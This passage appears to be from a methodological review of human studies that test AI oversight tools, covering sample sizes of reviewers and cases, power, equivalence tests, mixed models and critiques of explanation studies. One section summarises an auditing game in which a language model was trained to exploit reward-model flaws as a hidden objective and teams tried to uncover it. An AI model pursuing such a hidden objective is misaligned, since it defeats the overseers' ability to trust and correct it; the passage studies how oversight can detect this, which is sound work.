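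People's ratings of explanations sometimes match how well they decide. In the LSAT study, people found the model's explanations clearest and also made the best decisions with them. But a researcher can discover this only by measuring the decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study in which how useful clinicians said explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* warns that people's reliance on an AI may change while their stated confidence stays the same.

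Confidence ratings are more useful when reviewers give one for each output and researchers compare them with the right answers. Researchers can then see whether reviewers are more suspicious of faulty outputs than of sound ones. An average over the whole session loses that information, because a reviewer who is confident only when wrong can have the same average as one who is confident only when right.

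## How many reviewers and how many cases

Forty reviewers who each judge 20 answers produce 800 judgements, but these contain less information than 800 independent observations. Judgements by the same reviewer all depend on that person's skill, and judgements of the same answer all depend on how difficult it is. If a reasoning trace exposes the error in one answer, nearly everyone who sees the trace may catch it. That adds perhaps 20 correct judgements, but they show only that the trace helped with that one answer.

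Researchers often account for differences between reviewers by averaging each person's judgements before running a test. Fewer account for differences between cases. If a study uses 20 answers and ignores the differences between them, a significant result supports a claim about how new reviewers would judge those same 20 answers, but an employer wants to know whether the tool helps with new answers.

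### Words, faces and X-rays

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark called this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs in an experiment, the result might not hold for other nouns and verbs. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated tests that ignored one of the two sources of variation. In extreme cases, these tests produced at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

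The warning changed language research but had less influence elsewhere. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny, showed that the same bias affects studies in which people respond to faces or pictures. They proposed a mixed model, which treats both the people and the stimuli as samples from larger populations. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (2017) and found that 63 should have treated their stimuli as a sample. They also reanalysed several datasets and found that ignoring variation between stimuli had inflated most of the test statistics by 50% to 200%.

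A whole literature can depend on one set of stimuli. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of the "risky shift", the finding that groups make riskier decisions than individuals. Nearly all the evidence came from a single set of problems, which later proved unrepresentative. Testing more people on the same problems could not have revealed this.

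Radiologists deal with the problem through multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several doctors read many scans and the analysis allows for variation in both. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design when it evaluates new imaging methods. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* reports that a typical study has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 scans showing disease and a similar number without. Studies of explanations often have many participants who each judge only a few items. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, analysed 705 people who judged ten items each.

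### The standard error of the tool effect

Suppose that n reviewers each judge the same m cases, half with the tool and half without, and that the half with the tool varies between reviewers. The squared standard error of the tool effect is then

SE² = τ_R² / n + τ_C² / m + 4σ² / (n × m).

This rearranges a formula from Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. τ_R is the standard deviation of the tool's effect across reviewers, so it is zero if the tool helps everyone equally. τ_C is the standard deviation of the effect across cases. σ is the standard deviation of the remaining variation in a single judgement, including luck, lapses of attention and the fit between a particular reviewer and a particular case. The 4 appears because each condition contains only half of the judgements.

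Adding reviewers shrinks the first and last terms but leaves the middle one unchanged. If the effect varies across cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, ten cases contribute 225 / 10 = 22.5 to the squared standard error. The standard error is therefore at least √22.5, or 4.7 points, so even with unlimited reviewers the study would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of ten points. Wells and Windschitl (1999) give three examples of experiments that did not use several instances of each kind of stimulus, and consider the resulting averages and error estimates "of no real value".

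A standard deviation of 15 points across cases is plausible for oversight tools, which tend to help a lot on some cases and not at all on others. If a tool raises accuracy from 50% to 100% on a fifth of the cases and does nothing on the rest, its average effect is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

The table assumes that the effect also varies across reviewers, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that σ is 40 points, a realistic value for right-or-wrong judgements at about 75% accuracy.

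| Reviewers | Cases | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 4.7 points |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 4.1 points |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 2.7 points |

Doubling the cases helps as much here as recruiting ten times as many reviewers. Radiology studies are usually short of readers instead. On the same assumptions, a study in which six readers read 119 scans both with and without a tool would have a standard error of about 4.8 points, mostly because it has only six readers. Judd and colleagues advise adding to whichever sample is smaller if people and cases vary about equally.

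Ignoring variation between cases makes an analysis look more precise than it is. With 40 reviewers and 20 cases, treating the 800 judgements as independent gives a standard error of about 3.1 points instead of 4.7. If the tool's average effect were zero, this analysis would still give a significant result about 20% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Averaging each reviewer's judgements first reduces this to about 15%. With 400 reviewers, both analyses would give a false positive more than half the time, because extra reviewers shrink the calculated standard error but not the error that comes from the choice of cases.

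Researchers can use more cases without giving any reviewer more work. If each of the 40 reviewers judged a different set of 20, the study would use 800 cases and the standard error would fall to about 3.4 points. Westfall and colleagues point out that the ordinary analysis by person is correct for this design. But finding 800 answers with known faults may be impossible. As a compromise, researchers could divide the reviewers into four groups of ten and give each group its own 20 cases. This would require only 80 cases and give a standard error of about 3.6 points.

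### What small studies can detect

With separate groups, differences in skill between reviewers no longer cancel. Suppose that there are 20 reviewers in each group, as in Cohen and colleagues' second study, and that individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference is

15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 4.7 points.

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or about 13 points. The exact t-test requires slightly more, and adjusting for a baseline test would reduce the figure. This calculation applies only to the cases in the study. To generalize beyond them, if there are ten cases and the effect varies across cases as before, the standard error rises to 6.7 points and the detectable difference to about 19.

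Few tools are likely to have effects this large, but small studies are common. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveyed 121 user studies of explanations and found that 81 had fewer than 100 participants in total. *It makes you think* (2025), a study of AI-assisted office work with 12 people per condition, reports that it had a 47% chance of detecting even a conventionally "large" effect on its questionnaires, and that the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power was 1.2 standard deviations.

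*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a study with 30 people per condition has less than 20% power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. This is true at the significance level of 0.005 that the guidelines recommend for new claims, where power is about 10%, but at the usual level of 0.05 power is about a third, which is still poor.

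Low power also makes significant results overstate the effect. Suppose the tool in the two-group example really adds five points. Only estimates above about 9.3 points are significant, so any significant positive estimate will be nearly double the true effect or more. About 18% of such studies will produce one, and these estimates will average about 12 points. If researchers publish mainly significant results, most published estimates will be inflated in this way. According to the same guidelines, effects in replications of social and behavioural research are typically less than half the original size. This kind of exaggeration would produce that pattern, though it may not be the only cause.

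### When no difference means no difference

A nonsignificant result may mean that the tool is useless or that the study is imprecise. If the two groups of 20 differ by two points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 11, so the tool could do moderate harm or considerable good. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) reports a null result and notes that its samples were too small to detect small effects.

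To show that a tool makes no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test. Before the study, they choose the smallest effect that would matter, say five points. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a benefit of five points or more and the other to rule out a harm that large. If the tests rule out both, the effect is probably too small to matter. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. In the example, the interval runs from about −6 to 10, so the study establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

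Showing equivalence usually takes a much larger study. For an 80% chance of showing it when the true effect is zero, the margin must be about 2.9 standard errors, so the standard error must be no more than 1.7 points. That requires about 155 reviewers per group instead of 20, even before accounting for variation across cases. If the effect varies across cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, the study also needs at least 78 cases, and more with any realistic number of reviewers.

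Radiology has examples of planning on this scale. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) aimed to show that a computer model performed about as well as human readers at rating image quality, within a fixed margin. The researchers calculated that every test scenario needed at least 640 cases, 160 for each of four readers.

### When each person meets both conditions

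Having every reviewer work both with and without the tool removes differences in skill between reviewers from the comparison. But reviewers improve with practice or get tired, and what they learn in one condition may affect how they work in the other.

Counterbalancing, in which half of the reviewers start with the tool and half start without it, keeps practice from biasing the estimate of the tool's effect. Suppose the tool adds six points and practice adds four points to everyone's second session. Reviewers who start with the tool score 6 − 4 = 2 points higher with it than without it, and those who start without it score 6 + 4 = 10 points higher. The average difference is six points, which is the tool's true effect.

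Counterbalancing does not remove carry-over, which occurs when using the tool changes how people later work without it. A reviewer who has seen several explanations of a model's arithmetic errors may keep looking for such errors without the tool. If this adds three points to their later session, the reviewers who start with the tool show a difference of 6 − 4 − 3 = −1. The other half still show ten, so the average is 4.5 and the study underestimates the tool's effect.

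Comparing only the first sessions avoids carry-over, because nobody has yet changed condition, but it is less precise because it compares different people and uses half of the data. Researchers can also test for carry-over by checking whether people who started with the tool score higher over both sessions combined, but this also compares different people and will often miss a carry-over large enough to matter.

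Leaving time between sessions, as in the aneurysm study, mainly helps people forget the cases. In *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, six readers judged the same 119 heart scans with and without a coloured overlay, at least two weeks apart. If the tool teaches a lasting skill, a gap helps less and separate groups are safer. Withholding feedback, as Bogani and colleagues did, also limits learning.

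### Many outcomes, many subgroups

A study has many chances to produce a false positive if it measures accuracy, hits, false alarms, speed, confidence and trust, and then analyzes novices and experts separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of 12 outcomes in 4 subgroups, which makes 48 tests. If the tool has no effect, an average of 2.4 of these tests will be significant at the 0.05 level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 91%.

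The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.001 here. This controls false positives but reduces power. With two groups of 20, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power would rise from about 13 points to about 20. A better approach is to choose one primary outcome in advance, as the guidelines recommend, and label the others exploratory.

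Testing whether a tool helps novices more than experts takes many more reviewers than testing whether it helps overall. Researchers must compare two effects, each estimated from half of the reviewers, and the standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many reviewers, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many. A significant effect among novices and a non-significant one among experts does not establish a difference, because the two estimates may be almost the same.

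### A model for right-or-wrong decisions

Mixed-effects models put reviewers and cases into one analysis. For a right-or-wrong judgement by reviewer i on case j, a suitable model is

log-odds of a correct judgement = β₀ + β₁x + (u_i + v_i x) + (w_j + s_j x),

where x is ½ with the tool and −½ without it. β₀ sets the overall level of accuracy and β₁ is the average tool effect in log-odds. If β₀ is 1.30 and β₁ is 0.41, an average reviewer on an average case goes from 75% to 82%.

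The remaining terms are random effects, meaning that the model treats them as draws from a population and estimates how widely they vary. The random intercepts are u_i, the reviewer's skill, and w_j, how easy the case is. The random slopes are v_i, how much more or less than average the tool helps this reviewer, and s_j, how much more or less it helps on this case. The variances of the slopes correspond to τ_R² and τ_C² in the standard error formula. Luck has no separate term because the model predicts a probability rather than a definite answer. Since log-odds are hard to interpret, researchers should also average the model's predictions over reviewers and cases and report the effect in percentage points.

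A similar model can separate better judgement from a changed readiness to flag. The outcome becomes whether the reviewer flagged the answer, and the fixed part becomes

log-odds of flagging = b₀ + b₁ × tool + b₂ × faulty + b₃ × tool × faulty,

with "tool" and "faulty" each coded as ½ or −½. b₁ is the change in readiness to flag and b₃ is the change in the ability to tell faulty answers from sound ones. In the earlier example, where hits rose from 50% to 70% and false alarms from 10% to 30%, b₁ is 1.10 and b₃ is −0.50. Reviewers flagged much more but discriminated slightly less well. (Replacing log-odds with the normal curve gives the same result in units of d′.)

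A statistical model needs a random slope for tool use across reviewers if they worked both with and without the tool, and across cases if they were judged both ways. When one group of reviewers uses the tool and another judges the same answers without it, the model needs a slope across cases but cannot estimate one across reviewers, whose intercepts absorb that variation. A model with only random intercepts allows some cases to be harder than others but assumes that the tool helps equally on all of them. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found that such models can produce "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives.

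Bogani and colleagues tested an AI system that first detects features people can understand, such as time pressure in an email, and then uses them to decide whether the email is fraudulent. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the detected features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the AI's verdict (p = .047). They randomly assigned 363 people to four conditions in this experiment, but the result comes from at most six emails. Their statistical model had random intercepts for people and emails but no random slopes.

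If the benefit of seeing the features varied across emails with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error with six emails would be at least 15 / √6, or 6.1 points. The 13-point difference would then be 2.1 standard errors from zero, but significance with so few emails requires about 2.6. The finding may be true, but it needs testing on many more emails that the AI gets wrong.

Sometimes the software cannot fit all the slopes, especially with few cases. Judd and colleagues suggest first dropping complex interactions that are unlikely to exist. Dropping the slope for cases just to get the model to run would bring back the problem that slope was meant to solve.

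These models also offer a better way to choose sample sizes. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used a standard formula for comparing groups of people, which called for 318 participants but did not account for variation between test questions. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) instead fitted a mixed model to a pilot study of 57 people and used it to simulate experiments of different sizes. The share of simulated experiments that detected the effect, which is an estimate of power, passed 80% at 300 participants. An oversight study can also simulate different numbers of cases, if its pilot includes enough cases to estimate how much the tool's effect varies between them.

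## Which published human studies hold up

Enough reviewers and cases make a study precise, but a precise study can still answer the wrong question. If people who have an AI's answer and an explanation outperform people who have neither, the explanation may have added nothing. Seven questions help to decide whether a human study can support a claim about an oversight tool:

- Did the researchers assign people to conditions at random, or randomise the order of conditions for each person?
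- Did a comparison group see the AI's answer without the explanation?
- Did the researchers score decisions against a known right answer?
- Could people have done better, both than reviewers without the tool and than someone who accepts everything the AI says?
- Were there enough cases, especially cases the AI got wrong?
- Did the researchers report how often people rejected wrong answers separately from how often they rejected right ones?
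- Did they fix the main analysis before they saw the data?

All seven concern the design, so a reader can answer them before looking at the result.

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, describe a study that relied mainly on participants' opinions. The 32 participants assessed AI systems using short or detailed descriptions of the training data. They gave higher ratings for trust, fairness and understanding with the detailed descriptions, and preferred them although they took more effort to read. Anik and Bunt also tried to measure actual understanding by asking people to list a system's strengths and weaknesses, but the lists were hard to mark because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same text. They acknowledge that nobody had to make a consequential decision and warn that the higher ratings may partly reflect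 an illusion of understanding. The study is useful for designing such descriptions, but it can't show that they improve oversight.

### What the meta-analyses measure

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Their analysis contains 370 effect sizes from only 106 experiments in 74 papers, because many experiments had several conditions or outcomes.

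People with AI help outperformed people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Neither showing the AI's explanation nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give these topics less attention, but their analysis doesn't justify that suggestion. It compared effect sizes from conditions with and without explanations, and many of these came from different experiments, with different tasks, AI systems and participants, so the comparison wasn't randomised even if every experiment was. The analysis could easily miss a benefit confined to some tasks. The researchers suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to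 test this. They also weighted effect sizes by their variance across participants, which doesn't account for whether an experiment estimated accuracy from 15 images or from 500.

The relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One research team used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule an AI. If so, experiments on laypeople doing tasks they are bad at may be a poor guide to how skilled reviewers perform.

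The same researchers published a much larger update in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, screen and read papers on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar, with people using AI doing better than people alone (by an effect size of 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

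This doesn't overturn the earlier result. People in the comparison conditions worked without any AI, so the gains include the value of the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many characteristics one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, in analyses they call exploratory. They found larger gains where the AI alone was stronger than people. If explanations were more common in those experiments, explanations would look helpful even if they had no effect. Small experiments also tended to report larger gains, which may reflect publication bias.

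Neither meta-analysis isolates what an explanation adds to an answer. An experiment with an answer-only group can do this, even if it is small.

### Easier to predict, harder to correct

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one of the first careful tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Thirty-two students took 39 tests, each with one of five explanation methods and one of two classifiers. One classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

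Each test had two parts. In one, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the other part, they predicted how the model would respond to altered inputs, before and after seeing explanations of its original outputs.

A typical item changed the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" by replacing the first words with "Mostly just bothers". The attribution method LIME had marked "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words. Both words remained, which suggested that the model would still classify the review as positive, and it did. Among students with LIME or one other method, correct predictions rose from three of six to five of six.

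The design has several strengths. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of cases the model got right and wrong, so students could not succeed by giving the true label, a shortcut that caused problems in later studies with model reviewers. Their confidence intervals accounted for variation among both students and items. They also checked for regression to the mean and found that the largest gains did not come from groups with low baselines.

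But Hase and Bansal had no group that repeated the test without explanations. They attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but students were seeing the examples and questions for the second time, so practice could account for some of the gain.

Two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11 points (95% interval 2 to 20), and a method that shows a similar known case, called a prototype, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 10 points (1 to 18). But there were 20 overlapping comparisons, and on average one would be significant by chance. Each of the ten combinations of method and data also had only about four tests, and an interval calculated from so few people tends to be too narrow, even if the calculation allows for differences between them. The results are promising but weak. Combining several explanation methods produced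 no clear gain.

The students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) dealt with this by alternating training and test questions.

Even a reliable gain in prediction would not show that people make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested this in a series of randomised, preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. All the models made predictions in the same way, but they differed in how many inputs they displayed and whether participants could see how the model combined them. Participants who could not see this still got the model's predictions, so they served as the answer-only group.

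People who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when this would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This is the strongest evidence in the older literature that a model can become easier to simulate without oversight improving. The sample was large, the comparison was the right one, and the researchers had fixed their analyses in advance. However, the result about mistakes depends on only a few unusual apartments. The models were also far simpler than a neural network, and a display that overloads a layperson might suit a trained auditor. The experiments don't show that transparency generally harms oversight, but they do show that researchers can't assume people will make better decisions because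 they can better predict a model's output.

### The explanation people prefer

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a prediction task with a decision task. Both tasks used 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of meals it rated as similar. In one case the AI misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four pictures made the mistake easy to see.

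In the prediction task, 183 people were told the true fat content and had to say what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions.

| What people saw with the picture | People | Accuracy |
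|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 46% |
| The AI's answer | 19 | 68% |
| The answer and an explanation | 65 | 74% |

Buçinca and colleagues report that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the answer alone (p = .02). Their test has 2,014 degrees of freedom, the number that results from treating all 2,016 answers by the 84 people in the last two rows as independent. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points between people, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points, and the six-point gain is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same pattern of significant results. This supports the finding, although an analysis that ignores differences between people could mislead both times. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 75%, so the people with explanations did no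 better than the AI alone.

The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more convincing, because each of the 65 people used both and the statistical test accounted for this. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time when shown similar meals and 48% of the time when shown ingredients. When the AI was right, the figures were 78% and 81%. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 with similar meals and 0.8 with ingredients, so the advantage of similar meals doesn't seem to come only from making people more suspicious of the AI. Yet 63% of people preferred the ingredients, and 65% trusted the AI more when it listed them.

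The prediction task did not show this difference. When the AI's explanation contained an error, people predicted its decision equally badly with both formats, with 40% and 41% accuracy. By a rough calculation, this gap differs from the 15-point gap in the decision task by about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention, because people who have to predict the AI's decision must study its explanation, while people judging a meal can ignore it.

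The way researchers observe people may have a similar effect. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people consider them more carefully. Think-aloud studies can show how people reason with a tool, but they may overstate how much attention people would give it at work.

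Other experiments also give little reason to trust ratings. Students in Hase and Bansal's study rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reason for the model's output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in correct predictions. Hase and Bansal rightly note that this doesn't prove there is no association, but it strengthens the case against choosing a tool by its ratings.

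### Does an explanation add anything to the answer?

Two studies from 2026 tested this for decisions based on tables of data. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people to predict either whether a pupil would pass a course or whether someone had a high income. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases drawn at random from a pool of 46 and received feedback after each decision.

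The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but they found no significant difference between the four conditions (p = .44). With 20 cases per participant, chance alone gives individual accuracies a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the actual standard deviation was close to this, the published test result implies that the four averages were all within about three points of each other, and the standard error of the difference between any two would be about 1.6 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

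The explanations did make people follow the AI more often, most clearly with the neutral style. An exploratory analysis suggests that people accepted more right and more wrong predictions, with at least as large an increase for the wrong ones. This looks like the shift in response criterion described earlier, but the analysis was not preregistered and the finding needs its own test.

Marusich and colleagues report recruiting 40 people for each of eight conditions, but their main text doesn't state how they assigned people to conditions. If they filled the conditions one after another, the groups could have differed in ways unrelated to the explanations. They probably assigned people at random and didn't report it, but random assignment is too important to assume.

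Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested feature attributions on tasks such as detecting card fraud and assessing credit risk. The attributions were Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, which compare the model's output with and without each input. Researchers disagree about how to remove an input. One version replaces it with zero, another with its average, and another with values from similar cases. The study compared eight versions with a control without explanations. Each participant worked in several conditions, in random order.

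The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews, or about 100 each. Only five were professional fraud analysts, although the paper's summary emphasises them. The test sets contained 801 cases across five datasets, far more than most studies of explanations use.

None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy. The odds ratios for a correct decision, compared with the control condition, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 and averaged about 0.95. These estimates are less precise than you might expect from the number of reviews. For the version based on similar cases, the odds ratio was 0.99 (95% interval about 0.68 to 1.44). If reviewers were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to 67% to 81% accuracy with this one. The data show no sign of a benefit, but they don't rule out a useful benefit or a similarly large harm. A single comparison between any explanation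 and none would have been more precise than eight separate ones.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations consistently increased confidence, and they warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough scrutiny. Confidence was higher with all eight versions than in the control condition, but the difference was about two standard errors or more for only four. Higher confidence also doesn't establish automation bias. To show that, the researchers would have to report whether explanations made people accept more of the model's wrong outputs, and they report only overall accuracy. People were much less accurate when the model's score was far off, but this could reflect either uncritical acceptance of the score or cases that were hard for both people and the model.

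These results are in line with Bansal and colleagues, who found no significant benefit from adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence. Lai and Tan's heatmaps did raise accuracy, but mainly because they led people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. For tables and short texts of this kind, common attribution methods and one-sided written explanations now seem unlikely to improve decisions much over showing the answer alone. The studies are much less informative about improvements of a few points, which could matter to an employer that makes many thousands of decisions.

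### Reasoning traces and false trust

Palod and colleagues' trial of reasoning traces is well suited to studying oversight. Participants had finished secondary school but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely on the text they were given. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants lost money for misjudging one. The researchers also reported results separately for right and wrong answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

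| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support the contrast they draw between reasoning traces and two-sided arguments. They conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people with traces accepted 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity was at least as high as that of people with two-sided arguments, and overall accuracy was the same in both groups.

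Some of the confusion comes from the measure in the paper's title, false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% among people who saw no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups, so every kind of explanation went with less false trust than none. Palod and colleagues attribute the 47.3% figure to people's limited knowledge, which is plausible. Like accuracy, false trust depends on how many wrong answers the test contains.

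The study is too small to rank the formats. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of around seven points, before allowing for differences between people and problems. The drop in accepted wrong answers with two-sided arguments is about one standard error. The rise in accepted right answers with traces is about two, but it is one of eight comparisons, and the paper's main text includes no significance tests. Half of all the judgements also came from just four problems that everyone saw.

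Two-sided arguments remain promising, partly because of a similar result in the law school experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where the most helpful explanations commented on every option, not just the AI's choice. A larger trial would need many more problems and should compare two-sided arguments with a simple warning that half the answers are wrong, since the warning might make people just as cautious.

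Helpfulness ratings were again a poor indicator of whether people caught wrong answers. People rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full trace helpful in 56.5%, but the one-sided argument led them to accept more wrong answers than in any other condition.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

None of these experiments tested sparse autoencoder features or asked people to find a hidden defect in a whole model. The best-known human study of that task is a 2025 blind auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

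Three of the teams had access to the model's weights and training data, so they could use sparse autoencoders and search the data as well as question the model. The fourth could only question the model through an ordinary interface. Only the first three teams found the objective.

The game shows that skilled people can uncover a hidden objective when they have this much access. It can't show how much interpretability contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. A team that can search the training data for suspicious documents may not need to look inside the model. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attacks designed to expose the hidden objective, and searches of the data, and nobody knows which teams would have failed without the autoencoders.

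Four teams would be too few to show that access mattered, even if they had differed only in their tools. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, it would be the team with restricted access one time in four. The teams may also have differed in skill, and all of them examined the same model, so a clue peculiar to that model could have decided the outcome. The study also included no harmless model, so it could not measure how often teams raise false alarms.

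To isolate how much interpretability contributes, researchers would have to give every team the same weights, data and time, and randomly assign some teams to use tools that read the model's internal activity. AuditBench made this kind of comparison with a model as the investigator, and several such tools helped on some targets and hurt on others. We still don't know whether they help human auditors, even though three well-equipped teams succeeded.

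### Grading the experiments

The table applies the questions to the six sets of experiments that compared explanations under controlled conditions. It leaves out the auditing game because most of the questions have no useful answer for a study with four teams and one model. All six scored people's answers against a known right answer, although Hase and Bansal scored predictions of a model's output rather than judgements about whether the output was correct. "Partly" in the cases column means the study had a reasonable number of cases overall but few people per condition or few AI errors per person.

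The two preregistered projects, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, both found that explanations did not improve decisions. The more encouraging results come from studies that report no preregistered plan. This could be a coincidence, since there are so few studies and their tasks are so different. But studies without a fixed plan are more prone to false positives, so the encouraging results need replication more urgently.

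| Study | Random assignment | Answer-only comparison | Room to improve | Enough cases | Right and wrong answers separated | Plan fixed in advance | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Yes | Partly: no group repeated the test without explanations | Yes | Partly | Does not apply | None reported | Weak: two methods may help people predict a simple classifier |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly: only between the two kinds of explanation | None reported | Moderate: when judging meals, people caught fewer AI errors with the explanation they preferred |
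| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Fairly strong: when estimating prices, people predicted a transparent model better but did not decide better |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | None reported | Weak: no sign that attributions improve risk decisions, but moderate effects remain possible |
| Marusich and colleagues | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory only | Yes | Moderate: written explanations brought no large gain in predicting income or exam results |
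| Palod and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None reported | Weak: traces and two-sided arguments may help people judge answers to problems they can't solve |

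## A design that could answer the question

Suppose an employer has reviewers check a language model's answers and wants to know whether to show them the model's reasoning trace as well. A randomised trial with 288 reviewers and 180 answers would have a good chance of detecting an improvement of five percentage points. It would take up to 1,100 hours of reviewing and about 600 hours of expert checking.

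### Finding the cases

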